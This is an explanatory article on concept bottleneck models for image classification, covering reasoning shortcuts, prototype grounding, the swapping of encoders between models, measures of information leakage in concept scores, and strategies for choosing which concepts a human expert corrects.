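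An encoder with a separate detector for each concept needs far fewer labels. For XOR, its two detectors are either both right or both flipped, so a single label for one concept is enough. If the label depends on whether an odd number of *n* concepts is present, any even number of detectors can be flipped, which gives 2^(*n*−1) solutions, including the intended one. Labelling *n* − 1 of the concepts once each rules out all the others, so nine labels are enough to eliminate the 511 shortcuts for ten concepts.

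These minimum counts assume an ideal encoder that treats every image of the same combination alike. A real network needs many labelled images to learn what a bone spur looks like. The counts still show why variety matters more than quantity. A thousand labelled pictures of the straight flush would not show what the encoder would output for the two of hearts without the four.

### Showing what a concept stands for

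The tests so far examine a finished model from outside. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a model in which a person can look up what each concept refers to. This prototype-grounded concept model (PGCM) predicts concepts by comparing parts of an image with a limited set of stored example pictures, called prototypes.

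A segmentation network first divides the image into parts, such as the hair and the face in a portrait. An encoder turns each part into a vector. The model compares this vector with those of the prototypes and uses a softmax to turn the similarities into probabilities. Each prototype has its own list of concepts, and the model assigns each image part the list of the prototype it most resembles. The label predictor then receives these concepts as either present or absent.

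A person can read the prototypes and their lists as a table. One row for a set of celebrity portraits pairs a picture of hair with "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". Reading the table by concept gives an explicit definition of each one. For example, a digit is a 3 if it looks like this picture or that one. Halfway through training, Colamonaco and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest image part from the training data, so that people see realistic pictures. They also recompute each prototype's vector from its picture, so that the vector contains only information that is in the picture.

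The table shows the accuracy of PGCMs and ordinary CBMs. For concepts it gives balanced accuracy, which counts present and absent cases equally.

| Images | Concepts, CBM | Concepts, PGCM | Task, CBM | Task, PGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of coloured digits | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Celebrity portraits | 81.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Birds | 89.9% | 90.0% | 63.6% | 63.4% |

The table of prototypes also makes errors easier to repair, since an ordinary CBM has no such list to correct. Colamonaco and colleagues trained PGCMs on digits with some wrong concept labels, so some prototypes showed one digit but were labelled as another. Removing the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

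Prototypes reveal more when the model divides the image more finely. For the digits and portraits, the model masks everything outside a part, so its prediction for that part cannot depend on the rest of the image. For the birds, Colamonaco and colleagues used the whole photograph as a single part. Each prototype is therefore a complete picture of a bird with a list of attributes, which cannot show whether the prediction of "black tail" depends on the tail. The tests with saliency maps and patches found the most problems on this bird dataset.

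Even with finer parts, a person can see which prototype the encoder chose but not why the encoder matched it to the input. A prototype that combines "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair" also does not separate the three concepts. Adding prototypes makes the model more accurate but gives people more to check, as Colamonaco and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments measure accuracy before and after corrections, not how reliably people would notice a misleading prototype among many good ones.

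### Exchanging parts between models

If "grey leg" means the same thing in two models, the label predictor of one should work with the concept encoder of the other. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, June 2026) tests this by training several CBMs with the same concept list but different random starting points, then swapping their encoders and label predictors. A large drop in accuracy means that an encoder and its label predictor have learned a way of encoding the concepts that the other models don't share.

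Five joint CBMs were trained on the birds with the concept labels at full weight (λ = 1). Species accuracy was 70.7% with the original pairs and 70.2% with exchanged parts. The result was very different on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes when the concept labels had less weight.

| Weight of the concept labels (λ) | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, exchanged parts | Agreement with concept labels |
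|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

Guessing gives 20% accuracy with five classes and about 50% for yes-or-no concepts. When the concept labels had the lowest weight in training, the models solved the task almost perfectly using concepts that bore almost no relation to their names. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez describe this as leakage. The analysis of reasoning shortcuts would also predict it, since the task alone allows many assignments of meaning and each model can learn a different one. The accuracy of exchanged pairs varied widely, which Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez attribute to some pairs happening to use matching codes. Every training image in these experiments had concept labels, so labels are not enough if the training objective gives them too little weight.

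As a remedy, they trained one encoder together with five label predictors, each with a random fifth of the concepts hidden, which makes it harder for the encoder and predictors to maintain a private code. At λ = 0.1, accuracy with exchanged parts rose from 26.1% to 48.6%, but agreement with the concept labels reached only 62.3%. Giving the concept labels more weight worked much better.

The good result for the birds is limited evidence that the models learned the intended concepts, because models that learn from the same labels can also learn the same substitution. If all five models infer the colour of the tail from the head, their parts will still be interchangeable. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez point out that if wings always appear against a blue background, an encoder may use the background as evidence for "wings" even when it learns from concept labels. Exchanging parts therefore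 detects meanings that differ between models, but detecting a mistake they share requires a test that changes the image, such as covering the tail.

Comparing several encoders can still reveal doubtful concept scores in individual photographs that have no concept labels. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five encoders agreed on the black plumage but gave "grey leg" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species. Across the test photographs, the more the encoders' disagreement affected the species prediction, the more often that prediction was wrong (a rank correlation of −0.46 with correctness). A user could treat such disagreement as a reason to check the leg herself, but this method requires training five models instead of one.

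## Measuring what else a concept score carries

Suppose two tosses of a fair coin settle everything about each X-ray in an invented dataset. The first toss decides whether the knee has a bone spur (*c*), and the second decides the answer that the model has to predict (*y*). Knowing about the spur is therefore no help in predicting *y*. An encoder gives these spur scores:

| Spur | *y* | Score |
|---|---|---|
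| Present | 1 | 0.95 |
| Present | 0 | 0.75 |
| Absent | 1 | 0.25 |
| Absent | 0 | 0.05 |

Every score rounds to the correct label, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the higher score in each pair marks *y* = 1, so a label predictor that has learned the four values can recover *y* every time. The true concept contains 0 bits of information about *y*, while the score contains 1 bit, the maximum for a coin toss. Covering parts of the X-ray would not reveal this leakage if the extra bit came from the spur itself, for example from its size.

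### Telling odd from even without fours and fives

Joint training can reward an encoder for adding such information, but Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage also occurs without joint training. They took images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, and removed every 4 and 5. They then trained an encoder on just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were absent from every image, so their true values did not indicate whether a digit was odd or even, and a label predictor that relied on them would be right 50% of the time. They then fixed the encoder and trained a label predictor on its two probabilities, and this predictor was right 69% of the time.

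Because a soft score reflects an image's distance from the concept's boundary, digits of different shapes get different scores even if none of them is a 4 or a 5. Here both scores correlated with the first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most (−0.72 and −0.67). In this set of digits, that component alone distinguishes odd from even 86% of the time.

In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) reproduced the effect with four clusters of points on a plane. The clusters lie at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2, with answers 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the concept is "above zero". Each side of zero has one cluster with each answer, so knowing the concept does not help predict the answer. An encoder that only learns to separate "above" from "below" might compute σ(height), which gives 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. These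 scores have the same pattern as those in the coin example, although the encoder's training did not use the answers. A label predictor was right 85.6% of the time with the encoder's scores and 49.5% with the rounded ones.

Lockhart and colleagues also repeated the digit experiment without 3s and 4s. Accuracy was 67.3% with scores and 50.5% with rounded scores. When they put the missing digits back, it was 64.2% and 59.6%, respectively. Someone who knew only whether each digit was a 3, a 4 or neither would be right about 60% of the time, being certain of a fifth of the digits and guessing the rest. The rounded scores match that figure, and the unrounded scores exceed it.

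Leakage of this kind can make a concept list look far more useful than it is. In another artificial task by Mahinpei and colleagues, a label predictor that received the true values of three concepts was right 74.5% of the time. With the encoder's scores, it was right 95.9% of the time, almost as often as a network without concepts (99.3%). Someone who compared only the last two figures might conclude that the three concepts explain nearly the whole task. When the encoder passed its scores through a sigmoid, accuracy fell to 89.5%, though the concepts and the task were the same.

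### Random concepts, hard concepts and concept whitening

The concepts do not need to be related to the task or mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of pixel values and defined each concept as whether an image lies on a given side of one plane. They then used these concepts to predict whether images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 showed an odd or even number.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy, hard concepts | Accuracy, soft concepts |
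|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A soft concept gives the label predictor the image's approximate distance from one plane. Enough of these distances determine the image's position, as distances to several landmarks determine a position on a map. The label predictor can then work almost as if it had the image itself, and predicting labels from the image was 99% accurate.

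The leakage in this experiment is the gap between the two columns, which grows from 3 to 14 percentage points. The figures for hard concepts, which made Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that rounding solves the problem, show that yes-or-no answers to a hundred meaningless questions can carry a lot of information about a digit. If those answers are correct, that information is not leakage, because the true labels contain it too.

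Hard concepts leak when the encoder's mistakes depend on the answer. In the coin example, suppose the encoder outputs only "present" or "absent", and its only mistake is to report a spur in a fifth of the X-rays that have no spur and *y* = 1. Its concept accuracy is 95%. It reports a spur in 60% of the X-rays with *y* = 1 and in 50% of those with *y* = 0, so its output contains 0.007 bits about *y*, compared with 1 bit for the soft score. Rounding removes most of the leakage here, though small amounts from many concepts could add up.

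Rounding also discards the encoder's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep it by running the encoder repeatedly with some neurons switched off at random (Monte Carlo dropout), rounding each result and passing on the average. On the digits, accuracy stayed at chance (50.2%), but averaging the soft scores instead of the rounded ones brought the leakage back, with an accuracy of 64.9%. On another set of points, where one of the two classes lay right on the concept's boundary, averaging the rounded scores raised accuracy to 95.2%, from 51.9% with ordinary rounding. They regard this gain as a proper use of uncertainty. Yet the true concept appears not to help with that task either, so the gain comes from information beyond the concept label.

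Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, makes the dimensions of a network's internal representation uncorrelated and rotates them so that each named concept lines up with one dimension. Mahinpei and colleagues used it on the digits 1 to 6, with the task of deciding whether a digit is less than 4. They lined up two dimensions with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left the others free. The result passed all three of the method's own checks for purity. But a small network given any single dimension could predict whether the digit was a 1, whether it was a 2, and whether it was a 3, each with over 95% accuracy. That is well above the roughly 83% accuracy of always answering "no".

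One reason is that each dimension in such a network is a grid of numbers. The purity checks reduce the grid to one number, but later layers can use the whole grid. Another reason is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a score that is −1, 0 or 1 equally often is uncorrelated with its square but determines it completely. The leakage also distorted the explanation of the answer. The final layer gave the first concept a weight of 0.874 and the second 0.056, though both matter equally for the task.

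### Leakage about the task and about other concepts

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) divides leakage into two forms. A concept's score can contain extra information about the label (concepts-task leakage) or about other concepts (interconcept leakage). Interconcept leakage can help a model too, because it gives the label predictor a backup when one concept score is wrong.

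Both definitions use mutual information. The entropy *H*(*y*) measures the uncertainty about *y* and equals 1 bit for a fair coin. The mutual information *I*(*a*; *b*) is the amount by which knowing *a* reduces the uncertainty about *b*. Concepts are often informative about the task and about each other in reality, so only the excess over the true labels counts as leakage. With *ĉ*ᵢ for the score of concept *i* and *c*ᵢ for its true value, the concepts-task leakage (CTL) score is

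CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

The interconcept leakage (ICL) score for concepts *i* and *j* is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *ĉ*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*ĉ*ᵢ)*H*(*ĉ*ⱼ)) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*c*ᵢ)*H*(*c*ⱼ))).

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and averaging each over the concepts gives one figure for the whole model. In the coin example, CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. For ICL, suppose the second coin also decides a listed concept, sclerosis, whose score is always exactly 0 or 1. The spur score has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. The sclerosis score has an entropy of 1 bit, and the two scores share 1 bit of information, so ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

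CTL and ICL are each computed from one or two scores at a time, so they can miss information that is spread over several. For example, if one score encodes the result of a third coin toss and another encodes whether that toss matched *y*, neither score alone gives any information about *y* or about the other score. CTL and ICL are then both zero, but a label predictor with both scores can compute *y*.

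Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by treating all the scores together. Their measure is

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

the information that the scores add about the answer for someone who already knows all the true concepts. It can also pick up more of the leakage from mistakes. For the hard encoder that sometimes reports a spur that is not there, it gives 0.054 bits instead of 0.007, because a person who knows that the knee has no spur can infer from a false report that *y* = 1.

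This quantity is hard to estimate. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together, then compare their average log losses. They tested this on artificial data with 50 or 200 concepts and 30 controlled levels of leakage. The estimates mostly fell as the leakage fell, and were most stable with boosted decision trees (XGBoost). Some estimates from the smallest datasets were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. They have not yet tried the measure on real datasets.

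### Comparing predictions from scores and from true concepts

A simpler check is to compare the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the scores with that of one trained on the true concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues used a similar check on single knee concepts. In the digit experiment, the predictor trained on the scores is 19 percentage points more accurate (69% versus 50%). But the check fails when the true concepts already determine the answer. A bird's 112 concept labels are enough to identify its species, so no set of scores can give higher accuracy, however much each score leaks.

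Debole and colleagues therefore compare partial lists. They sort the *k* concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to *k*, they train a linear classifier on the first ℓ scores and another on the first ℓ true values, and call the difference between their F1 scores gap_ℓ. Their measure is

LEAK = Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / Σ_ℓ (1 − F1_ℓ),

where F1_ℓ is the result with true values. The denominator is the largest improvement that would be possible. Suppose that there are two concepts, that the true values give an F1 score of 0.5 for the first alone and 0.8 for both, and that the model's scores give 0.7 and 0.8. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, and LEAK is 0.2/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.29.

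An older measure, the oracle impurity score (OIS), deals with leakage between concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed it in 2023. For every pair of concepts, a small network tries to predict the true value of concept *j* from the score of concept *i*, and πᵢⱼ is its AUC. Doing the same from the true value of concept *i* gives a baseline. The OIS is

(2/*k*) ‖π(*ĉ*, *c*) − π(*c*, *c*)‖,

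where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences. In the coin example with sclerosis as a concept, the spur score predicts sclerosis with an AUC of 1 where the true spur label would manage 0.5. Nothing else differs, so the OIS is 0.5. Without sclerosis on the list, there would be no pair to compare, and the OIS could not register the leaked bit at all.

Debole and colleagues calculated LEAK and a variant of the OIS for CBMs with human and machine-made concept labels. Higher values of either metric are worse.

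| Model | 3D shapes, LEAK | 3D shapes, OIS | Faces, LEAK | Faces, OIS | Birds, LEAK | Birds, OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human or true labels | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| CBM with LLaVA's labels | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

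Good concept labels did not prevent leakage. On the face images, the CBM with human labels leaked most through "big lips" and "bald". For every model, a classifier given all 39 concepts still did better with the scores than with the true values, so some of the extra information must have come from outside those concepts.

The two measures often disagree. On the birds, the CBM with human labels has the worst LEAK and the best OIS. On the 3D shapes, VLG-CBM has the best LEAK and ties for the worst OIS. One explanation is that scores can get a good LEAK by containing little information of any kind, and VLG-CBM's predictions on the shapes were close to guessing. LEAK also doesn't count information that a linear classifier cannot use. In the coin example, the best single cut-off on the spur score predicts *y* correctly only three times out of four, though the score determines *y* completely.

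### Which measures predict what happens after corrections

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* tests the measures against the effect of interventions. It replaces all of a model's concept scores with the true values, records the accuracy of the resulting label predictions, and subtracts this from the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true values. A large shortfall means that the model's own label predictor depends on something in the scores other than the concepts.

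Ordinary accuracy does not reveal such a shortfall. Two CBMs trained on pictures of 3D shapes, one with a concept weight λ of 0.1 in its joint loss and the other with 0.01, both scored 100% on concepts and on the task. When all the concepts were set to their true values, the first model kept its full task accuracy, while the second's was 67 percentage points lower. The second model was leakier by both CTL and ICL, but the OIS varied too much between repeated calculations to separate the two.

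The next table shows how closely each measure correlated with the shortfall across dozens of CBMs per dataset. The concepts were unrelated or weakly related to each other in some versions of the artificial data and strongly related in others.

| Data | Relation between concepts | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial numbers | Weak | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Artificial numbers | Strong | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
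| 2D shapes | None | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 2D shapes | Strong | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes | None | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes | Strong | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | As in the photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | As in the photographs | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL did better than the OIS on all eight and was the only measure with a statistically significant correlation on every one. ICL did better than the OIS on five, so the paper's claim that both new measures systematically outperform it holds only for CTL. For models with hard concepts, CTL and ICL were close to zero, but the OIS was well above zero, at levels similar to those of models that leaked heavily. A related measure, the niche impurity score (NIS), tests whether groups of concept scores can predict a concept outside the group. It was high for every model and tended to be lower for the leakier model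 in a pair.

The CBMs for each dataset differed mainly in λ and in whether they passed on probabilities or logits, and both settings affect leakage as well as the response to corrections. These correlations are therefore good evidence that CTL can help a builder choose these settings, but weaker evidence that it can compare models of quite different designs.

### Reducing leakage through training choices

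According to the same paper, giving the concept labels more weight in joint training reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. When this weight, λ, was above about 10, leakage sometimes increased again or the model failed to learn the task. On the artificial numbers, only three of five training runs with λ this high reached a task accuracy above 90%. Logits leaked more than probabilities even at the best λ, which suggests that a yes-or-no concept should not have a score that can encode much finer distinctions.

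The choice of label predictor also affects leakage. A linear predictor is the easiest kind to understand, but it cannot represent a rule such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present". If the task follows such a rule, joint training can push the encoder to put the combination into one of the concept scores. In seven of nine comparisons, CBMs with a linear predictor leaked more when the true rule was non-linear. Simplifying the label predictor to make the model easier to understand may therefore make its concepts harder to interpret.

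### Penalising the extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the usual loss requires each score to predict its concept but never requires it to contain nothing else. Their Minimal CBM adds that requirement. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the score towards 3 whenever the concept is present and towards −3 whenever it is absent. The joint loss becomes

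*L*_Y + β*L*_C + γ Σⱼ (*g*ⱼ(*x*) − *m*ⱼ)²/2,

where *g*ⱼ(*x*) is the score before noise and *m*ⱼ is 3 or −3. The model then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. Without the noise, the encoder could satisfy the penalty with tiny differences between scores, and the label predictor could amplify them.

The coin example shows why the penalty works. Its four scores, as logits, are about 2.94, 1.10, −1.10 and −2.94. The penalty is almost zero for the outer two and 1.81 for the inner two, so it averages 0.90. Perfect knowledge of *y* can lower *L*_Y by at most ln 2, or 0.69. With γ = 1, this leakage therefore adds more to the total loss through the penalty than it can remove from *L*_Y.

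To see how much information remains, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known properties from the concept list. For the birds, they kept the attributes in 12 groups and withheld those in the other 15. For each withheld property *n*, they measured how much uncertainty the scores removed once the true concepts were known, as a share of the property's total uncertainty, *I*(*n*; *ĉ* | *c*)/*H*(*n*). The table gives the average share and the accuracy of the answers for an ordinary CBM and for Minimal CBMs with a low and a high γ.

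| Data | Withheld information, CBM | Low γ | High γ | Task accuracy, CBM | Low γ | High γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| 3D shapes | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

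For the objects and the 3D shapes, a high γ removed the withheld information entirely, and accuracy fell sharply. The task is to name an object's shape, and the listed concepts carry little information about it, so nearly all of the ordinary CBM's accuracy had come from leakage. Two designs that round the concepts before predicting the answer also reached only 24% and 30% accuracy.

The low γ is less successful than its figure of 2.5% for the 3D shapes suggests, because that figure covers only the colours of the floor and the wall, which Almudévar and colleagues had withheld. The model still named 100% of the shapes correctly, compared with about 30% with hard concepts, so its scores must also have leaked the shape itself, which the measure leaves out.

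On photographs, the penalty had much less effect. With a high γ, the withheld information on CIFAR-10 fell by less than one percentage point, while accuracy fell by more than three. The reduction on the birds, from 3.8% to 2.4%, is not much larger than the variation between training runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the information completely remains difficult for varied images. The penalty did, however, reliably remove information irrelevant to the task. The ordinary CBM's scores reduced the uncertainty about one such property by 7.4% for the objects and 20.6% for the 3D shapes, and both figures fell to zero even with a low γ.

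Rounding the concept scores is the obvious alternative, and it lowers accuracy about as much. The two designs with rounded concepts reached 75.5% and 73.5% on the birds, 68.9% and 62.3% on CIFAR-10, and 89.9% and 91.8% on the animals. Almudévar and colleagues argue that their model's lower accuracy is not a defect, because the lost accuracy had depended on information outside the concepts. This argument is convincing for the artificial images, where every model got all the concepts right. On the birds, however, a high γ also lowered concept accuracy slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%, so worse concept scores may explain some of the loss.

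In practice, a builder has no labels for the information that the concept list omits, and so cannot measure it when choosing γ. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using the OIS instead. Across the designs they compared, its rank correlation with the withheld information was between 0.66 and 0.90, depending on the dataset. This seems to contradict the OIS's poor results in the tests with interventions, but a high rank correlation only requires leakier designs to get higher values. A measure can achieve that even if it never falls to zero, and more easily when the designs differ as much as a Minimal CBM and an ordinary one. The OIS may therefore be good enough to compare such designs on one dataset, but a single value is weak evidence of whether a particular model leaks.

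## Correcting concepts by hand, in simulation and with real users

To correct a concept in a CBM, a person overwrites the concept's predicted value and reruns the label predictor, but not the concept encoder. Suppose the invented knee model from the worked example mistakes an artefact for a bone spur. Its scores are 0.90 for spur, 0.80 for narrowing and 0.10 for sclerosis, and it predicts a grade of 2.21. When a radiologist sets the spur score to 0, the label predictor returns 0.3 + 0 + 0.96 + 0.05 = 1.31.

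Concept accuracy measures only whether the encoder detects the spur. Correcting the spur score also tests how the model uses it. If the label predictor ignores that score, the grade stays at 2.21. If information about the supposed spur has leaked into the sclerosis score, part of the error remains after the correction.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) describes experiments that test whether a model relies on its concepts by replacing their values with correct ones and with deliberately incorrect ones. The more a model relies on its concepts, the more accuracy it should gain from the correct values and lose from the incorrect ones. When every value was wrong, a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector, lost less accuracy than the paper's own design. This suggests that the CEM depends less on the values a person can change, although the paper says the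 difference could instead come from its own design's larger bottleneck.

### A simulated expert

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who always supplies the dataset's label, rather than asking radiologists or birders to correct the models. For the knees, they used held-out X-rays to measure how much supplying each concept's true value on its own improved the predicted grade, then corrected the most useful concepts first. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 grade points to about 0.3.

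Most of the knee concept labels come from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues take the result as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They say only careful studies with people could establish this.

The independent model gained most from correction. Before correction it was slightly less accurate than the sequential and joint models, but with all ten concepts corrected it was the most accurate. Its label predictor was the only one trained on true concept values, which are what the expert supplies. The other two were trained on the encoder's scores, which are distributed differently.

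Correction can also remove information that a model was using. In the worked example, X-rays A and B both show a spur and a narrowed joint but no sclerosis, and their true grades are 2 and 3. An expert who corrects all three concepts enters 1, 1 and 0 for both knees, so the label predictor returns 2.5 for both.

| Encoder trained on | Answers for A and B before correction | Total squared error | Answers after correction | Total squared error |
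|---|---|---|---|---|
| concepts only | 2.21 and 2.21 | 0.67 | 2.50 and 2.50 | 0.50 |
| concepts and grade | 2.01 and 2.385 | 0.38 | 2.50 and 2.50 | 0.50 |

Both rows use the same label predictor. Correction helps the encoder trained only on concepts and harms the jointly trained one, whose uncorrected scores carried information about the size of the spur. Something similar may explain why the error of Koh and colleagues' joint knee model with λ = 0.01 rose slightly when they supplied the true concepts.

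One of their results remains unexplained. When they replaced the three-layer label predictor with a linear one, the knee models were about as accurate as before, but corrections helped them less. Corrections helped less even in the independent model, whose predictor was trained on true concept values. Perhaps the grade does not depend linearly on the true concepts, but this matters little until corrections remove the larger errors made in reading the X-ray.

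### Standing in for "present" and "absent"

The knee concepts are graded quantities, so Koh and colleagues could copy the true value into the model. Their sequential and joint bird models pass on logits, and a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so they used the 95th percentile of each concept's training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". If 95% of the logits for "black wing" lie below 2.9, correcting the concept to "present" sets its logit to 2.9.

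The effect of such a correction depends on how common the concept is. Suppose an attribute is present in a tenth of the photographs, about average for the bird attributes, and the encoder scores every bird with the attribute above every bird without it. The 95th percentile is then the median score of the birds that have the attribute. Half of them already score higher, so an expert who confirms the attribute lowers their scores. The rarest attributes on the list are typical of only ten of the 200 species, or 5%, so their 95th percentile falls at the border between "absent" and "present".

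Setting corrected concepts to these two percentiles may have weakened the effect of corrections, but *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (October 2026) still does it.

### Which concept to ask about first

Checking 112 attributes for every photograph would take longer than looking up the bird. Koh and colleagues reduced the work by correcting related attributes together. By naming the wing colour once, the expert corrects "black wing", "red wing" and all the other wing colours. Species accuracy still rose substantially only after several groups of corrections, probably because the experimenters chose the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird.

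*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* compares several rules for choosing which concept to correct next. One simple rule picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. On the bird dataset, halving the species error took 12 corrections with this rule and 43 with random choice. When the expert corrected whole groups of concepts, it took 7 of the 28 groups with this rule and 11 with random choice. A rule that always corrected the largest mistake did very well, but it requires knowing the true values in advance, so it is useful only for comparison.

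These counts include concepts that the model had already predicted correctly. If the probability of "black wing" is 0.55 and the wing is black, replacing 0.55 with 1 counts as an intervention. This can still improve the answer of a model with soft concepts, because the label predictor receives a more definite score, but it would change nothing in a model with hard concepts.

Choosing concepts by uncertainty alone can waste the expert's time on ones that hardly affect the answer. Suppose the invented knee model gives sclerosis a score of 0.45 and narrowing a score of 0.70. Sclerosis is less certain, but its weight is only 0.5, so learning its true value would change the grade by at most 0.28 points. Narrowing has a weight of 1.2 and could change the grade by up to 0.84 points. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the expected change is about 0.25 points for sclerosis and 0.50 for narrowing,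 so the radiologist should check the joint space first.

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* combines both considerations with the cost of asking. Each concept *i* that the expert has not yet checked gets the score

α × uncertaintyᵢ + β × influenceᵢ − γ × costᵢ,

and the model asks about the concept with the highest score. Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept prediction, and influence is the expected change in the probability of the class that the model currently favours. Held-out data determine the weights α, β and γ. The model recalculates the scores after every answer, so the order of questions differs from image to image. For chest X-rays, the costs were 1, 3 or 10, depending on how hard an observation is to label. Someone without medical training can see a support device, but other findings require a radiologist.

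This rule clearly beat a fixed order of questions on birds, knees and chest X-rays, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain. After five questions, the abstract gives a gain of 5–10% over competitive alternatives, while the results section gives 20–25% over any fixed order. A comparison method that used the true answers to choose its questions did even better, so there is room for improvement.

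The answers again came from dataset labels rather than people, which makes some of the questions unrealistic. In one example, the rule selects a question about the shape of a bird's wing because the wing is closed in the photograph and the model cannot infer its shape. A user with only the photograph could not see the shape either, but the simulated expert can answer because the label describes the species.

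The bird results exaggerate the value of corrections for the same reason. In *A Closer Look*, correcting all the concepts reduced the species error to zero. Since the species determines all 112 labels, each label the simulated expert supplies helps narrow down the species, whether or not the photograph shows the attribute. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images, about 29% of the answers were still wrong after every concept had been corrected. For models trained sequentially or jointly, corrections increased the error on these images, whichever rule was used to choose the concepts. *A Closer Look* suggests that the limited list of concepts is partly responsible.

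In the experiments, a fixed number of corrections reduced the error more when they could be divided unevenly across a batch of photographs than when each photograph got the same number. A hospital could likewise have its radiologists concentrate on the X-rays with the least certain scores. The rules that estimate each concept's effect on the answer require two extra runs of the label predictor per concept, but these runs normally cost far less than an expert's time.

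### Letting one correction change other concepts

In an ordinary CBM, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. If a user tells the model that a bird is mainly yellow, the score for "yellow crown" stays the same, although the two usually go together. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the effort of correcting a CBM to this limitation. They report that an ordinary bird CBM needed 13 corrections per photograph to raise its accuracy from about 68% to 90%.

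To fix this, Singhi and colleagues add a small network that receives the full list of concept values after each correction and predicts new values for the concepts the user has not checked, leaving the user's own values unchanged. They train it by simulating sequences of corrections on the training images, so it needs no labels beyond those of the original CBM, and a builder can add it to a finished model. In some cases it reduced the number of corrections needed to reach a given accuracy by over 70%.

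Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the links into the model itself. For each image, their encoder predicts a joint normal distribution over the logits of all concepts, which includes how strongly each pair of logits varies together. When a user corrects concept *i* by moving its logit from μᵢ to ηᵢ, the expected logit of another concept *j* becomes

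μⱼ + (Σⱼᵢ/Σᵢᵢ)(ηᵢ − μᵢ),

where Σⱼᵢ is the covariance of the two logits and Σᵢᵢ is the variance of the corrected one.

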